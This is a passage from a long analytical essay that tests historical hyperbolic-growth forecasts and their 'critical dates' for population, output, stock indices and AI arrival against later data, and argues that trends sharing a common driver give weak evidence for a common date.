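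Between the last two rows, the date receded by 48 years in 48 years, as it would under exponential growth. But averages over half a century understate the shift. Von Hoerner's growth rate of 2.0 percent for 1972 gives a critical date of 2022. The rate has averaged only 1.44 percent since then, so it must have ended well below that. If it fell steadily, it was about 0.9 percent in 2022, which puts the date at around 2135. The estimate therefore moved by about 113 years in 50, or more than two years per year, as it does on the logistic curve.

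Someone who repeated the calculation every few years could have seen that the forecast was failing about half a century before its November 2026 date. The growth rate peaked around 1970, and from then on the estimated date moved later by at least a year every year.

### Charlemagne, Elizabeth I and Napoleon

In their 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues made a claim that sounds like an early version of this test. They wrote that Charlemagne, given their formula and the population evidence available to him, could have predicted the critical date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about 10 years.

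The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the date was also getting closer. As a share of the time remaining, the margin is about 24 percent for Charlemagne in 800 (300 years), 26 percent for Elizabeth in 1600, 14 percent for Napoleon in 1805 and 15 percent for the 1960 paper.

The evidence is a bigger problem. The paper mentions only "simple calculations" and does not print them. Its population figures for early centuries are later reconstructions. Charlemagne had no estimate of the world's population and did not know the Americas existed. On the 1960 curve, the population in his time was growing by 0.08 percent a year. To predict the date to within 300 years, he would have had to know that the rate was between 0.065 and 0.107 percent.

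Even a modern scholar would struggle to calculate the critical date from the populations at the time of Christ and in 800. On a simple hyperbola that ends in 2027, the population grows by 65 percent between those dates. If the estimated ratio of the two populations is 10 percent too low, the critical date moves to 2443, and if it is 10 percent too high, the date moves to 1779. Published figures differ by more than 10 percent. The 1960 formula gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ and 157 million in 800, while Modis, in 2012, put the earlier number at about 150 million. Combining his figure with the formula's value for 800 gives almost no growth in eight centuries and a critical date around the year 19,000.

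Napoleon would have had a better chance, but not with the doubling method. With Hart's figures, an observer in 1805 would get a date after 2088, which misses the 1960 date by more than 60 years instead of 30.

All three rulers also had the formula itself. A ruler with the same numbers but no formula might just as well have drawn an exponential and found no date. So the claim is about the reconstructed past, in which earlier stretches of the curve point to roughly the same century as later ones. It does not show that anyone alive at the time could have known the date. The same problem applies to Alexander's economists in ancient Egypt and Rome, who would have had little use for modern methods without modern estimates of their own past.

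## What it adds when several trends point to the same date

One record rarely fixes a critical date well. The case looks much stronger if several records give the same date, and this is Johansen and Sornette's main argument. They used eight series, of which two were world population and world economic output over the past two thousand years, and six were share indices. The Dow Jones series starts in 1790 and the Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1871. The other four start in the 20th century and cover Latin America; Europe; Europe, Australia and the Far East together; and the whole world. Johansen and Sornette called it "quite remarkable to say the least" that all eight agreed on the approximate date. How remarkable it is depends on how they got the dates and on whether the series could easily have disagreed.

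### How Johansen and Sornette arrived at 2052

Many combinations of critical date and exponent fitted the data about equally well, with errors differing by a few percent at most. Johansen and Sornette therefore began by fixing the date, trying 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for output and the share indices. For each date, they plotted the series against the time remaining on logarithmic axes and looked for a straight line.

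They judged the lines straight enough for 2040, 2050 and 2060, with later dates giving larger exponents, so the test can't show that the date is 2050. (Yakovenko quotes exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 for world population, but they belong to the world share index.)

Next they let the date vary. Of the six share indices, only the Dow and the S&P gave results they considered reliable. The dates for these two and for population were later than any they had tried, and they still thought the data too noisy to locate the date well.

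Finally, they added oscillations around the rising trend. As the critical date approaches, each wave is about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. This moved the dates for population and the Dow earlier, into the 2050s.

| Series | Dates tried | Free fit | With oscillations |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 2030, 2040, 2050 | 2078 | 2056 |
| World output | 2040, 2050, 2060 | none reported | none reported |
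| Dow Jones | 2040, 2050, 2060 | 2068 | 2053 |
| S&P | 2040, 2050, 2060 | 2067 | none reported |
| Four other share indices | 2040, 2050, 2060 | none reported | none reported |

Only two of the eight series have a fitted date in the 2050s. The dates also agreed before the oscillations were added, but on a date around 2070. If changing the method moves the dates by 15 to 22 years and they still agree, their agreement is little evidence of which date is right.

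The oscillations also made the curves very flexible. For population, they raised the number of adjustable values from four to seven, with at most 19 data points to fit. The typical error fell by about three quarters, but the fit had a second solution, with a date of 2079.

The Dow curve had nine adjustable values and so many rival solutions that Johansen and Sornette needed extra criteria to choose between them. They required the frequency of the waves and two other values to lie in ranges based largely on their earlier work on stock market crashes, and discarded most of the fits for failing this test. The remaining five gave dates of 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. The last two fitted clearly worse, but the error for 2046 was less than a hundredth of a percent larger than for 2053. Johansen and Sornette then cited the nearly equal frequencies of the waves in the Dow and in population as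 further support, although their criteria had already excluded any Dow fit with a very different frequency.

The margin of ten years comes from population alone. To see how stable the date was, Johansen and Sornette repeated the population fit with some points removed or added. Leaving out the earliest points changed little. Leaving out the latest ones changed a good deal:

| Population data up to | Critical date | Time remaining at the end of the data (years) |
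|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

They set the 1970 result aside as discrepant. The others range from 2043 to 2062, or 2052 give or take ten years. But the table can also be used to test whether the date moves as data are added. With 30 more years of data, the critical date moved 28 years later, almost as much as it would under exponential growth. A margin that treats this drift as random scatter is too narrow, because the next decades of data would probably move the date later still.

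### Sandberg's objection

The first version of the paper, from February 2000, gave the shared date as 2058, give or take five years. The published version gives 2052, just outside that range. In a mailing list post titled *A (not very convincing) singularity paper*, Sandberg (2000) called the paper a good example of the dangers of curve-fitting and wrote that, with these equations, the authors were "bound to get a singularity *somewhere*".

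He was right that the date is one of the equation's parameters, so a fit will normally return some value for it. A series that barely accelerates will give a date in the very distant future, so a date within a century suggests that growth was speeding up. The date cannot confirm that the series was heading for infinity, because that is an assumption of the fit.

Sandberg also complained that the population data came from before the slowdown in birth rates. The published fits include data up to the end of the 1990s, but the slowdown hardly affected the shape of the simplest one. On the curve that ends in 2078, population was growing by 2.4 percent a year in 1999. By Johansen and Sornette's own figures, population took 12 years to grow from 5 billion to 6 billion, an average of 1.5 percent a year.

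### A dated forecast for the Dow

Johansen and Sornette extended their Dow curve and forecast that the index, then at about 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026.

According to S&P Global's *The Dow’s 1,000-Point Milestones*, the Dow first closed above 30,000 in November 2020, above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. The first forecast was a few years early, a fairly small error over two decades. The second was far off. According to finanzen.ch's *Anleger in New York halten sich zurück* (2026), the Dow closed at 50,761 on 4 December 2026, after a high for the year of 54,744.

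The Dow's growth rate has fallen, though it should have risen on a curve approaching a critical date. Between November 1972 and March 1999 the Dow rose tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000, or about 9 percent a year. From March 1999 to February 2026, a period of about the same length, it rose only fivefold, to 50,000, or about 6 percent a year. High inflation in the 1970s explains part of the difference. The Dow's failure to reach 100,000 is not in itself evidence against the critical date, because a plain exponential at the earlier rate would have missed by more, putting the Dow at around 115,000 by now.

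Johansen and Sornette warned that extending the curve close to the critical date was unreliable, but 2026 was still 27 years before that date. They also found it interesting that their numbers were similar to those in three popular books, which forecast a Dow of 36,000, 40,000 and 100,000. All three books came out in 1999, after the index had doubled in less than four years, and the data for the fit ended in December of that year. The books and the curve agreed because they reflected the same boom.

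### Why linked quantities share a date

Sandberg's objection explains why each series has a date, but not why the dates are similar. Johansen and Sornette attribute this to the links between population, capital and technology. Two equations are enough to show how it works. Let N be the number of people and A the level of technology:

dN/dt = aNA

dA/dt = bNA

Here a and b are positive constants. In the first equation, better technology raises the growth rate of the population. In the second, a larger population speeds up technological progress. If either quantity were held constant, the other would grow exponentially and never reach infinity.

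Dividing the second equation by the first gives

dA/dN = b/a

so every additional person comes with the same additional amount of technology. It follows that

A = (b/a)N + c

where c depends only on the starting values. On a graph of A against N, history is a straight line. If N becomes infinite on some date, A must do so on the same date.

To check that N does become infinite, put this expression for A into the first equation:

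dN/dt = bN² + acN

This is exponential growth with an added N² term, so N ends up on a hyperbola, 1 / (b(t_c − t)).

The table below uses a = b = 0.01 and starts with N = 1 and A = 2. The last column is N times A, a simple measure of economic output.

| Year | People (N) | Technology (A) | Output (N × A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5 |
| 50 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 27 |
| 65 | 22.7 | 23.7 | 537 |
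| 69 | 317 | 318 | 101,000 |
| 69.3 | no value | no value | no value |

Output grows much faster than people or technology because it is the product of the two, but it has the same critical date, as does any other product of N and A. An analyst could fit curves to ten such quantities and find 69.3 every time, but all ten fits would be evidence about a single process.

Johansen and Sornette work through more general versions. In one, population stays constant and new technology depends on existing technology and capital. Technology alone would reach infinity only if it fed back on itself more than proportionally. If capital grows too, a weaker feedback is enough, and both reach infinity at the same time. They also describe a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which output per person stays at subsistence level. Output is then a fixed multiple of population, so the two cannot have different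 dates.

The links between the trends explain the shared date better than they explain the fitted curves. For output and share prices, Johansen and Sornette fitted curves in which the *logarithm* of the quantity follows a power of the time remaining until the critical date. In their linked equations, the quantity itself follows such a power, so it grows far more slowly near that date. The model therefore doesn't produce the curves they used to estimate the date.

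The historical data are linked as well. Nobody measured world output in the year 1000, so economic historians estimate it by multiplying estimated population by estimated income per person. Since income per person changed little for most of the past two thousand years, the output series is largely the population series multiplied by a roughly constant number.

Yakovenko's work on carbon dioxide is a simpler example. His forecast that population and yearly emissions will both peak in 2030 uses one estimated date for both. From 1700 to 2000, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for every additional billion people. If population follows a hyperbola during that time, so does the rise in carbon dioxide, with the same critical date. Yakovenko therefore set the critical date for carbon dioxide to 2030, the date from his population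 fit, and adjusted only the other values.

Two trends point to the same date only as long as the link between them holds. The straight line relating population to carbon dioxide bent after 2000, because population growth slowed while carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries, kept accumulating.

### Independent signs and a common driver

A common driver is a cause that moves several trends at once. It makes their agreement on a date weaker evidence, by an amount that can be calculated.

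Suppose that 1 percent of periods end in a break. One kind of sign, such as a curve whose critical date is near, appears before 60 percent of breaks and in 20 percent of periods without one, so its likelihood ratio is 3. A forecaster observes three such signs.

If the signs are independent, all three appear before 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent, of the breaks and in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, of the other periods, so the combined likelihood ratio is 27. If one driver produces all three signs, they always appear together, so seeing all three is as likely as seeing one. The table gives the result for 10,000 periods, 100 of which end in a break.

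| Relation between the signs | Breaks with all three signs | Other periods with all three signs | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 22 of 100 | 79 of 9,900 | 21% |
| One common driver | 60 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 3% |

In both cases the forecaster has seen the same three curves point to the same date. The difference between 21 percent and 3 percent comes entirely from how often the signs appear together when no break follows.

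Most real cases are somewhere in between. How much a second trend adds depends on how much more probable it is before a break than otherwise, *given the first trend*. Suppose the first trend has a likelihood ratio of 3, the second multiplies that by 1.5, and the third by 1.2. The combined ratio is then 5.4, and the probability of a break rises to about 5 percent.

Agreement is still useful when the trends have a common driver, because it is evidence of that driver. If population had pointed to 2050 and output to 2300, a single process like the one in the equations could hardly have produced both. Averaging several estimates can also give a more precise date, provided their errors are independent. If three estimates are each uncertain by 15 years, their average is uncertain by about 9. That precision would be useful to someone who already had good reason to expect the curve to continue.

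But agreement is no reason to expect that, because trends with a common driver also fail together. In the example above, suppose people decide in year 50 to have just enough children to keep the population constant at 4.7. Technology then grows exponentially, at 4.7 percent a year. In year 69.3, when it was predicted to become infinite, it is only 14. Changing one of the two equations has removed the critical date from population, technology and output, even though the three curves agreed perfectly the day before the change.

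### Trends that nobody reports

Even independent trends can agree by chance if the analyst has enough of them to choose from. Suppose 20 independent trends have nothing to do with any coming break, and each has a one-in-ten chance of giving a date in a particular 20-year window. If the analyst names three in advance, the chance that all three give a date in the window is one in a thousand, but the chance that at least three of the 20 do is about one in three. The analyst can then write about those three and leave out the rest, perhaps without meaning to mislead, because a trend with no clear date seems irrelevant.

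To discount for this, a reader needs to know how many trends the analyst tried. Johansen and Sornette are fairly open about this, reporting that most Dow fits failed their criteria and that four share indices were too noisy for a free fit. Yet they count all eight series as agreeing in their summary. The half-joking essay on five AI measures is more open about the ones that gave no date.

Counting loosely matching dates as agreement has a similar effect. Johansen and Sornette wrote that their results "confirm and extend" the 1960 analysis, although its date, 2026, is well outside their range. In a last-minute note, they called it striking that three French researchers had independently found a date of 2080, give or take 30 years, from a list of economic crises since the Neolithic. That 60-year range overlaps with theirs only between 2050 and 2062. With margins this wide, most dates in the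 21st century would have counted as compatible.

### Turchin's combined case for 2030

*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) combines different methods as well as different trends. Turchin makes the modest claim that there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI capable of causing a global catastrophe will arrive before 2030. He supports it with five lines of evidence that he calls "partly independent": the growth of computing hardware, the growth of neural networks, surveys of experts, hyperbolic curves with critical dates around 2025–2030, and an argument from the rising number of people who think about the future of AI.

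For the hyperbolic curves, the original dates in his table hardly converge, although he writes in the heading that all projections converge around 2030. The dates are 2026 from the 1960 population paper, 2004 from Panov, 2040 from Schmidhuber, and 2005–2030 from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the great change came before 2005 or after 2030, and he did not get that range by fitting a curve.

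Turchin then updates the dates, moving Panov's to 2024 and Schmidhuber's to 2036 and using 2030 for Vinge. The average is 2030, but any set of dates has an average, whether or not they are close together.

The new date for Panov's scheme depends heavily on the choice of events. In the scheme, each epoch is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Turchin takes the latest turning points to be the end of the Cold War in 1991 and the start of the neural network boom in 2012. These are 21 years apart, so the next gaps are about 8 years, 3 years and so on. They add up to 12.6 years, which puts the critical date in 2024. If the second turning point were one year later, the critical date would be 1.6 years later. At the end of 2021, Turchin noted that he saw no sign of the acceleration the scheme called for, apart from the pandemic.

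The argument from the number of people interested in AI is just as flexible. Turchin assumes that the present is a random moment in the history of AI research, which he dates from 1951, and gets a 50 percent chance of advanced AI by 2085. He then divides the remaining 67 years by ten, because the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold, and gets 2025. He calls this speculation. An argument that can give either 2085 or 2025 adds little to other evidence for a date near 2030.

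The surveys support his 10 percent, but not a convergence on 2030. The largest one he cites put the chance at about 16 percent by 2030 and the median date around 2061.

The other problem is that the lines of evidence overlap. Larger neural networks need more hardware, the experts in the surveys know about both, and the number of researchers rose because the networks worked so well. Suppose each of the five lines of evidence would double the odds on its own. If they were independent, they would multiply the odds by 32. If four of them reflect the same boom in AI and only the hyperbolic curves are separate, they would multiply the odds by 4.

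Even that may overstate the evidence from the curves. Turchin acknowledges that population stopped following its hyperbola as early as the 1960s. He suggests counting people and computers together, because that total is still growing very quickly. It may be, but the date of 2026 came from a fit to population, and a new quantity would need its own fit. His figures on hardware and neural networks are direct evidence about AI, and a forecaster can weigh them without any critical date.

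## Whether long-run data follow the curve to its date

A shared critical date is useful only if the quantities keep following their curves. World population is the best case to check, because the counts since 1950 are good and the critical date from the 1960 paper has now passed.

### World population since 1960

The table compares von Foerster and colleagues' published formula with later population counts. Most of the counts are mid-year figures from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*. The rows for 1987 and 1999 use the years when the population passed 5 and 6 billion.

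| Date | 1960 formula (billions) | Count (billions) | Count compared with formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7% above |
| 1972 | 3.43 | 3.83 | 12% above |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5.0 | 6% above |
| October 1999 | 6.83 | 6.0 | 12% below |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.85 | 73% below |
| 2024 | 76.2 | 8.14 | 89% below |

For about three decades, the world's population was ahead of the formula. The mathematician James Serrin published "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science* in 1975, and Umpleby followed with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. In a 2010 conference talk, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the critical date, but concluded that the newer data no longer supported the model. Bystroff (2021), in *Footprints to singularity*, says the formula stayed within 8 percent of the true population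 for 40 years. This slightly overstates the fit, since the gap was 12 percent in 1972 and 12 percent in the other direction in 1999.

The growth rate, however, had already departed from the curve in the 1960s. In the World Bank counts, the population grew by 2.1 percent every year from 1963 to 1971, while on the 1960 curve the rate should have risen from about 1.5 to 1.8 percent. The population was growing faster than the formula required, but its constant rate made the growth exponential rather than hyperbolic.

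In 1987 the population was still 6 percent above the curve, but it was growing by about 1.8 percent a year and would have needed 2.5 percent to keep pace. Because the number of people is the sum of all past growth, the curve took about six more years to catch up. A forecaster who watched only the total would have noticed the break some 30 years late.

### Yakovenko's four stages

Yakovenko used population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 to test how far back the hyperbola goes, and found that a single curve does not fit. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew almost exponentially, doubling roughly every 1,900 years. Growth then became faster than exponential, following a curve with a critical date in the year 3130. Around 1700 the number of people added per year roughly quadrupled, and the population moved to a new curve with a critical date of 2030. Since 2000 the population has been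 departing from that curve too.

The change around 1700 moved the critical date 1,100 years closer. If the population had stayed on the older curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number. On Yakovenko's numbers, even perfect population data in the year 800 would have given a date in the 32nd century, which counts against the claim that Charlemagne could have predicted, to within 300 years, the date published in 1960. The change also shows that a trend can rise above its curve, so a distant critical date doesn't guarantee that nothing will happen soon.

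Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. The timing fits this explanation slightly poorly, because in 1700 Britain was almost alone in burning much coal, and most of the world's people lived elsewhere. His main evidence is the straight-line relation between population and carbon dioxide, but this relation would also appear if population growth had begun for some other reason and the larger population then burned more fuel.

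Other equations fit similar data but give very different dates, or none. Bystroff fitted the population up to 1970 with a curve whose growth rate grows exponentially, so it rises faster than an exponential but has no critical date. Sojecka and Drozd-Rzoska (2024), in *Global population*, also found a new pattern beginning around 1700, and their equation for it becomes infinite around 2216. The acceleration after 1700 is clear, but whether the curve becomes infinite in 2030, in 2216 or never depends on the choice of equation.

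### A peak in place of infinity

Yakovenko's most original step is a formula for what happens near the critical date. On a simple hyperbola, 1/N falls in a straight line:

1/N = (t_c − t) / C

Yakovenko replaces this line, which reaches zero at t_c, with

1/N = √((t_c − t)² + τ²) / C

where τ is a constant number of years. With his values, t_c is 2030, τ is 32 years and C is 263 billion person-years.

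Long before the critical date, τ makes almost no difference. In 1700, with 330 years remaining, the square root is 331.5. The effect of τ grows as the date approaches. In 2030 no time remains, but the square root is still 32, so 1/N stays above zero and N peaks at C/τ, or about 8.2 billion. His full fit, which includes a small correction, gives 8.23 billion.

Yakovenko calls this an "avoided crossing". He took the idea from quantum physics, where two energy levels that seem about to cross often bend away from each other.

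After 2030 the time remaining is negative, but its square is positive, so the curve falls exactly as it rose. The curve gives a population of 5.82 billion in 2062, the same as in 1998. Nothing in the data up to 2023 shows such a decline.

The date of the peak also depends on the formula. Yakovenko reports that hyperbolas ending in 2040 or 2050 fit the data well up to 2000, but he rejects them because no value of τ then makes his formula fit the later years. A formula that avoids infinity in a different way could give a different date. The physicist Sergey Kapitza, whose proposal Yakovenko discusses, assumed that the population's yearly increase peaks at the critical date and that the population then levels off without falling. He first put that peak around 2007 and later moved it to 2000.

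Yakovenko suggests that the population avoids infinity in this way because growth cannot keep accelerating once the world changes substantially within a single human lifetime. He measures this by the growth time, which is 1 divided by the growth rate, and on his curve it never drops below about 64 years. But the actual growth rate in the 1960s was 2.1 percent, which gives a growth time of 48 years. His curve also puts the highest growth rate in 1998, when the actual rate had been falling for more than 25 years. The curve fits the number of people well but the growth rate badly, so it isn't a good guide to when or why the slowdown began.

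### The forecast of 8.23 billion

By United Nations figures, the world's population passed the maximum Yakovenko forecast about five years early. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses those figures, gives 8.232 billion people in mid-2025 and 8.301 billion in mid-2026.

However, he fitted his curve to World Bank data, which he warns run slightly lower. Trading Economics' *World* gives the World Bank's figure for 2024 as 8.142 billion. At 0.8 percent growth, that count would also have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2025) puts the 2025 population at only 8.1 billion, so by its count the maximum is still ahead. The agencies' counts differ by more than a year's growth, so the total alone is a poor test.

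Growth rates are a better test, because a constant error in the count hardly affects them. On Yakovenko's curve, growth should have slowed from 0.84 percent in 2021 to 0.58 percent in 2024. In the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*, it rose from 0.83 to 0.96 percent. Part of that rise may be a recovery from the pandemic, but even in the first year after his data end, from mid-2023 to mid-2024, the curve adds only 47 million people, while the World Bank's rate implies about 78 million.

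The predicted decline is even harder to believe. The population would have to fall from 8.23 billion in 2030 to 5.82 billion in 2062, a loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years. About 60 million people die each year now. If that number stayed constant, the fall would take 40 years even with no births. Deaths will rise as the population ages, but a decline this fast would still require a catastrophe or an almost complete end to births.

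UN DESA's *WPP2024 Key Messages* projects a population peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The U.S. Census Bureau projects a peak of 10.9 billion in 2098. Yakovenko replies that the UN has been moving its peak closer and will probably continue to do so. He may be right, since birth rates have repeatedly fallen faster than expected. But even if the UN's date is decades too late, the peak would still come well after 2030. He also writes that a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings. His account of the past would be unaffected, but the height and date of the peak are the parts of his theory that the future can test.

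### Why more output stopped producing more people

Scott Alexander's essay *1960* gives a cause for the break. He credits most of the essay's good ideas to a conversation with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

Alexander argues that for most of history, the feedback loop between population and technology depended on food. Discoveries increased the food supply, so more people survived to make further discoveries. In the 20th century, people began having fewer children than they could afford to feed. Output kept growing, but population no longer grew correspondingly, which broke the loop. As in the earlier example of a constant population, technology can then keep growing exponentially without a critical date. Alexander says the break came around 1960 and "cancelled" the singularity.

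His essay also gives an unusual account of the Industrial Revolution. Christiano suggests that technology eventually began to improve faster than the population could grow, so the gains went into higher incomes instead of more people. On this view, total output stayed on the same hyperbola throughout. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, but they could not replace the missing inventors. Alexander admits that this account depends on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye and dismissing many outliers. In Britain, he finds only a rough fit to a hyperbola, between about 1650 and 1850.

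Bystroff instead attributes the slowdown to food scarcity. In his model, the population follows the food supply, and the destruction of ecosystems has been reducing the number of people the Earth can feed. He concluded in 2021 that the population might soon peak or had already done so. If scarcity were the main cause, the slowdown should have started where food was scarcest. But, as Alexander points out, population growth levelled off earlier in the advanced countries than in the world as a whole. That fits a change in how many children people want much better than it fits a shortage of food.

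But falling birth rates alone cannot explain why the growth of *output* stopped accelerating around 1960. Fewer births in 1965 would not have reduced the number of researchers until about 1990. The population has also kept growing, from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 8.3 billion now. In the simplest version of the model, in which technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, technological progress should now be almost three times as fast as it was in 1960. Alexander's graphs instead show growth in income per person levelling off or even slowing.

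Something else must have held growth back. Alexander mentions that discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones are used up, which may be at least as important as the birth rate. He also suggests that artificial intelligence could close the loop again by turning money directly into researchers. If discoveries are getting harder, though, closing the loop may not be enough to restore hyperbolic growth, because the number of researchers would also have to grow fast enough to compensate.

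### World output

The record of world output matters more for the present than the record of population, because output could in principle accelerate again without more people. The three best-known analyses of the output record reach different conclusions.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman fitted a growth curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE and added randomness to the equation. In each short period, the economy grows by an amount that depends on its size, plus or minus a random shock. Each period starts where the last one ended, so a plague or a lucky century affects everything that comes later. Running the equation forward many times gives a range of critical dates instead of one, and half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047.

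This expresses uncertainty better than a margin around a fitted date because it allows for future shocks, but it assumes that the feedback still works. Roodman's equation predicts the economy's growth rate from its size, and in recent decades the economy has grown more slowly than predicted. In the earlier example where output is people multiplied by technology, a critical date 27 years away would require growth of about 7 percent a year now, but the world economy grows by about 3 percent.

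Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the long-run course of the economy is unstable, not as a literal forecast, and he considers collapse as well as explosion. If his model is right, we live within a few decades of a great change, though the margin of error is wide. But the slow growth of recent decades counts against the model, much as slowing population growth counted against the 1960 formula even while the population was still larger than the formula predicted.

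The economist Robin Hanson instead fitted two million years of world output with a few exponential periods, or modes, of hunting, farming and industry in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). Output grew about a hundred times as fast in each mode as in the one before. A series of increasingly steep exponentials can look much like a hyperbola over a long period, especially if the changes between them are gradual, as Hanson found the change from farming to industry was.

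Hanson's reading would lead us to expect the steady growth since the mid-20th century, because growth within a mode has no critical date. But each mode increased world output by a factor of a few hundred before the next one began, and he wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century, with an economy that doubles in days. The evidence is weak because the pattern depends on only two changes of mode. A forecaster who accepts the pattern should expect little warning from the growth rate, which stays roughly constant until the next mode takes over.

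Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), doubts that the ancient data can decide between these readings. Most figures for the distant past are little better than guesses. The jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution is well established, but it is compatible with both a new exponential mode and a hyperbola. To support a hyperbola, the data would have to show growth speeding up steadily for thousands of years before the jump, and Garfinkel does not think they are reliable enough.

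Modest errors in early population estimates could account for all the acceleration in Yakovenko's population curve before 1693. The curve rises from about 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE to about 50 million in 3000 BCE, 190 million at the time of Christ, and 580 million in 1693. If the true numbers for the two middle dates were 80 million and 290 million, the population would have grown exponentially, at a constant rate, for the whole 11,700 years. Nobody counted the world's people in 3000 BCE, and an estimate for that date could easily be too low by a third.

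The estimates also come from different sources for different periods. Yakovenko's series uses one historical database up to 1799, a second from 1800 to 1949, and modern records after that. The problem is worse for output, since early incomes are guesses too. Alexander calls his graph of income per person "really sketchy" because he had to leave out the periods when incomes fell.

If Garfinkel is right, economic history gives little reason either to expect a new acceleration or to rule one out. A forecaster would have to rely on evidence about what is driving growth now. But doubts about the data do not explain the hyperbola's poor fit since 1960, because the data for that period are good.

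### Is the bend itself the transition?

Believers in the critical date can reply that population has done just what the theory predicts. Nothing can become infinite, so a bend near the date *is* the transition. Johansen and Sornette take this view when they describe the peak in population growth around 1970 as the rounding of a sharp corner. Korotayev likewise defined the singularity as the point where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, in an interview with IQ.HSE, the research magazine of Moscow's Higher School of Economics.

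Anyone in 1960 who predicted that population growth would change fundamentally within a lifetime was right, and the hyperbola was a good reason to think so. But the prediction follows from arithmetic, because the hyperbola goes to infinity at the critical date and a real population has to leave it before then. This is true whether the date marks a deep change in society or has no meaning, so the bend is about equally probable in both cases and its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

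Defenders of the theory can cite the bend as support only if they specify what kind of bend would count against the theory. The most obvious test is timing. Population growth stopped accelerating in about 1963, 64 years before the 1960 paper's date and 89 years before Johansen and Sornette's. If the theory required a bend within 20 years of the critical date, the population data would refute it. If it allows 90 years on either side of 2052, the transition could fall anywhere between 1962 and 2142, a period that includes almost any turning point in the lives of people now living.

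If the critical date is a property of the world as a whole, one might expect countries to leave the curve at about the same time. In Alexander's account, Britain left its hyperbola around the second half of the 19th century, and the world did so around 1960. That looks more like countries changing one by one as their circumstances change, with the world date only an average. A defender of a single critical date could say that the transition starts in the richest countries and spreads, but would then have to say how long that should take.

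What happens afterwards also matters, because a critical transition leads to a new regime, while an ordinary slowdown might lead to a stable population or even renewed growth. Yakovenko's version is the best in this respect because it specifies a maximum and a date, but it is already doing poorly.

A less precise claim about a new regime may do better. *Long-term population projections*, a 2024 study, extends the UN's figures beyond 2100 under different assumptions about birth rates. In one scenario, women everywhere eventually have 1.66 children on average, as in the United States in 2020. About a third of people already live in countries with lower rates. In this scenario, the world's population falls so far that the present looks like a brief spike, with far fewer people before and after.

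This would make our time unusual in a way unrelated to the infinity that the hyperbola predicts. But the evidence for it comes from birth rates, and the forecast doesn't depend on the hyperbola. If birth rates recovered to slightly above two children per woman and stayed there, the population would level off instead of collapsing, and its long-run graph would show a step rather than a spike.

Korotayev's version is harder to test because it has several dates. His analysis of major events gave a critical date around 2029. In the interview, he says that a singularity already occurred in 2018, a new acceleration will begin around 2030, and it will end in another singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. A slowdown at almost any time in this century could fit one of these dates.

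The last date comes from a scheme that divides history into four cycles of production. Korotayev gives the lengths of the first three as 30,000, 9,400 and 525 years, and expects the current one, which began in 1955, to last between 135 and 160 years. The cycles get shorter by factors of about 3, then 18, then 3 or 4, so no simple rule predicts the length of the next one. He relies on the phases within each cycle, which he says always take up the same shares of its length. Since the current cycle is in the second of its six phases, an error in dating the first phase would shift the end of the cycle by several times as much.

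He does make one prediction that could fail fairly soon. He expects the technological boom of the 2030s to raise world economic growth, but not back to the level of the 2000s, let alone the mid-20th century. If the world economy grows faster in the 2030s than it did in the 2000s, he was wrong to say that the world had entered a long slowdown.

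## How likely it is in advance to live near a break

A forecaster who takes a critical date in the near future seriously still needs a prior, which is the probability they would assign to a break before looking at any curve. If breaks are rare relative to the length of a human life, few people should expect to witness one.

In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the essayist Freddie deBoer estimated how likely a person is to live through the most important period in history. He was responding to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects AI to bring about the greatest upheaval in history. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer assumes they will last another 50,000. A long life covers 100 of those 300,000 years. He gives this share as 0.33 percent and asks why anyone would assume that the most important period falls within it. The correct share is ten times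 smaller, 0.033 percent or one in 3,000, which strengthens his argument.

DeBoer's principle is named after the Copernican principle in cosmology, which is the assumption that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged place. He wants commentators to assume the same about their place in history. He accepts that a time can be special but demands extraordinary evidence, partly because people tend to overrate their own time. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 to raise a prior of one in 3,000 to 50 percent. The growth curve in the earlier example had a ratio of 5, which would raise this prior to less than 0.2 percent.

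### Years, people or progress

In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Scott Alexander objects that deBoer treats every year as equally likely to contain the event. That works for asteroid strikes, which don't depend on what people do. Loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, Alexander argues that the probability of other events is spread evenly over people or over progress rather than over years.

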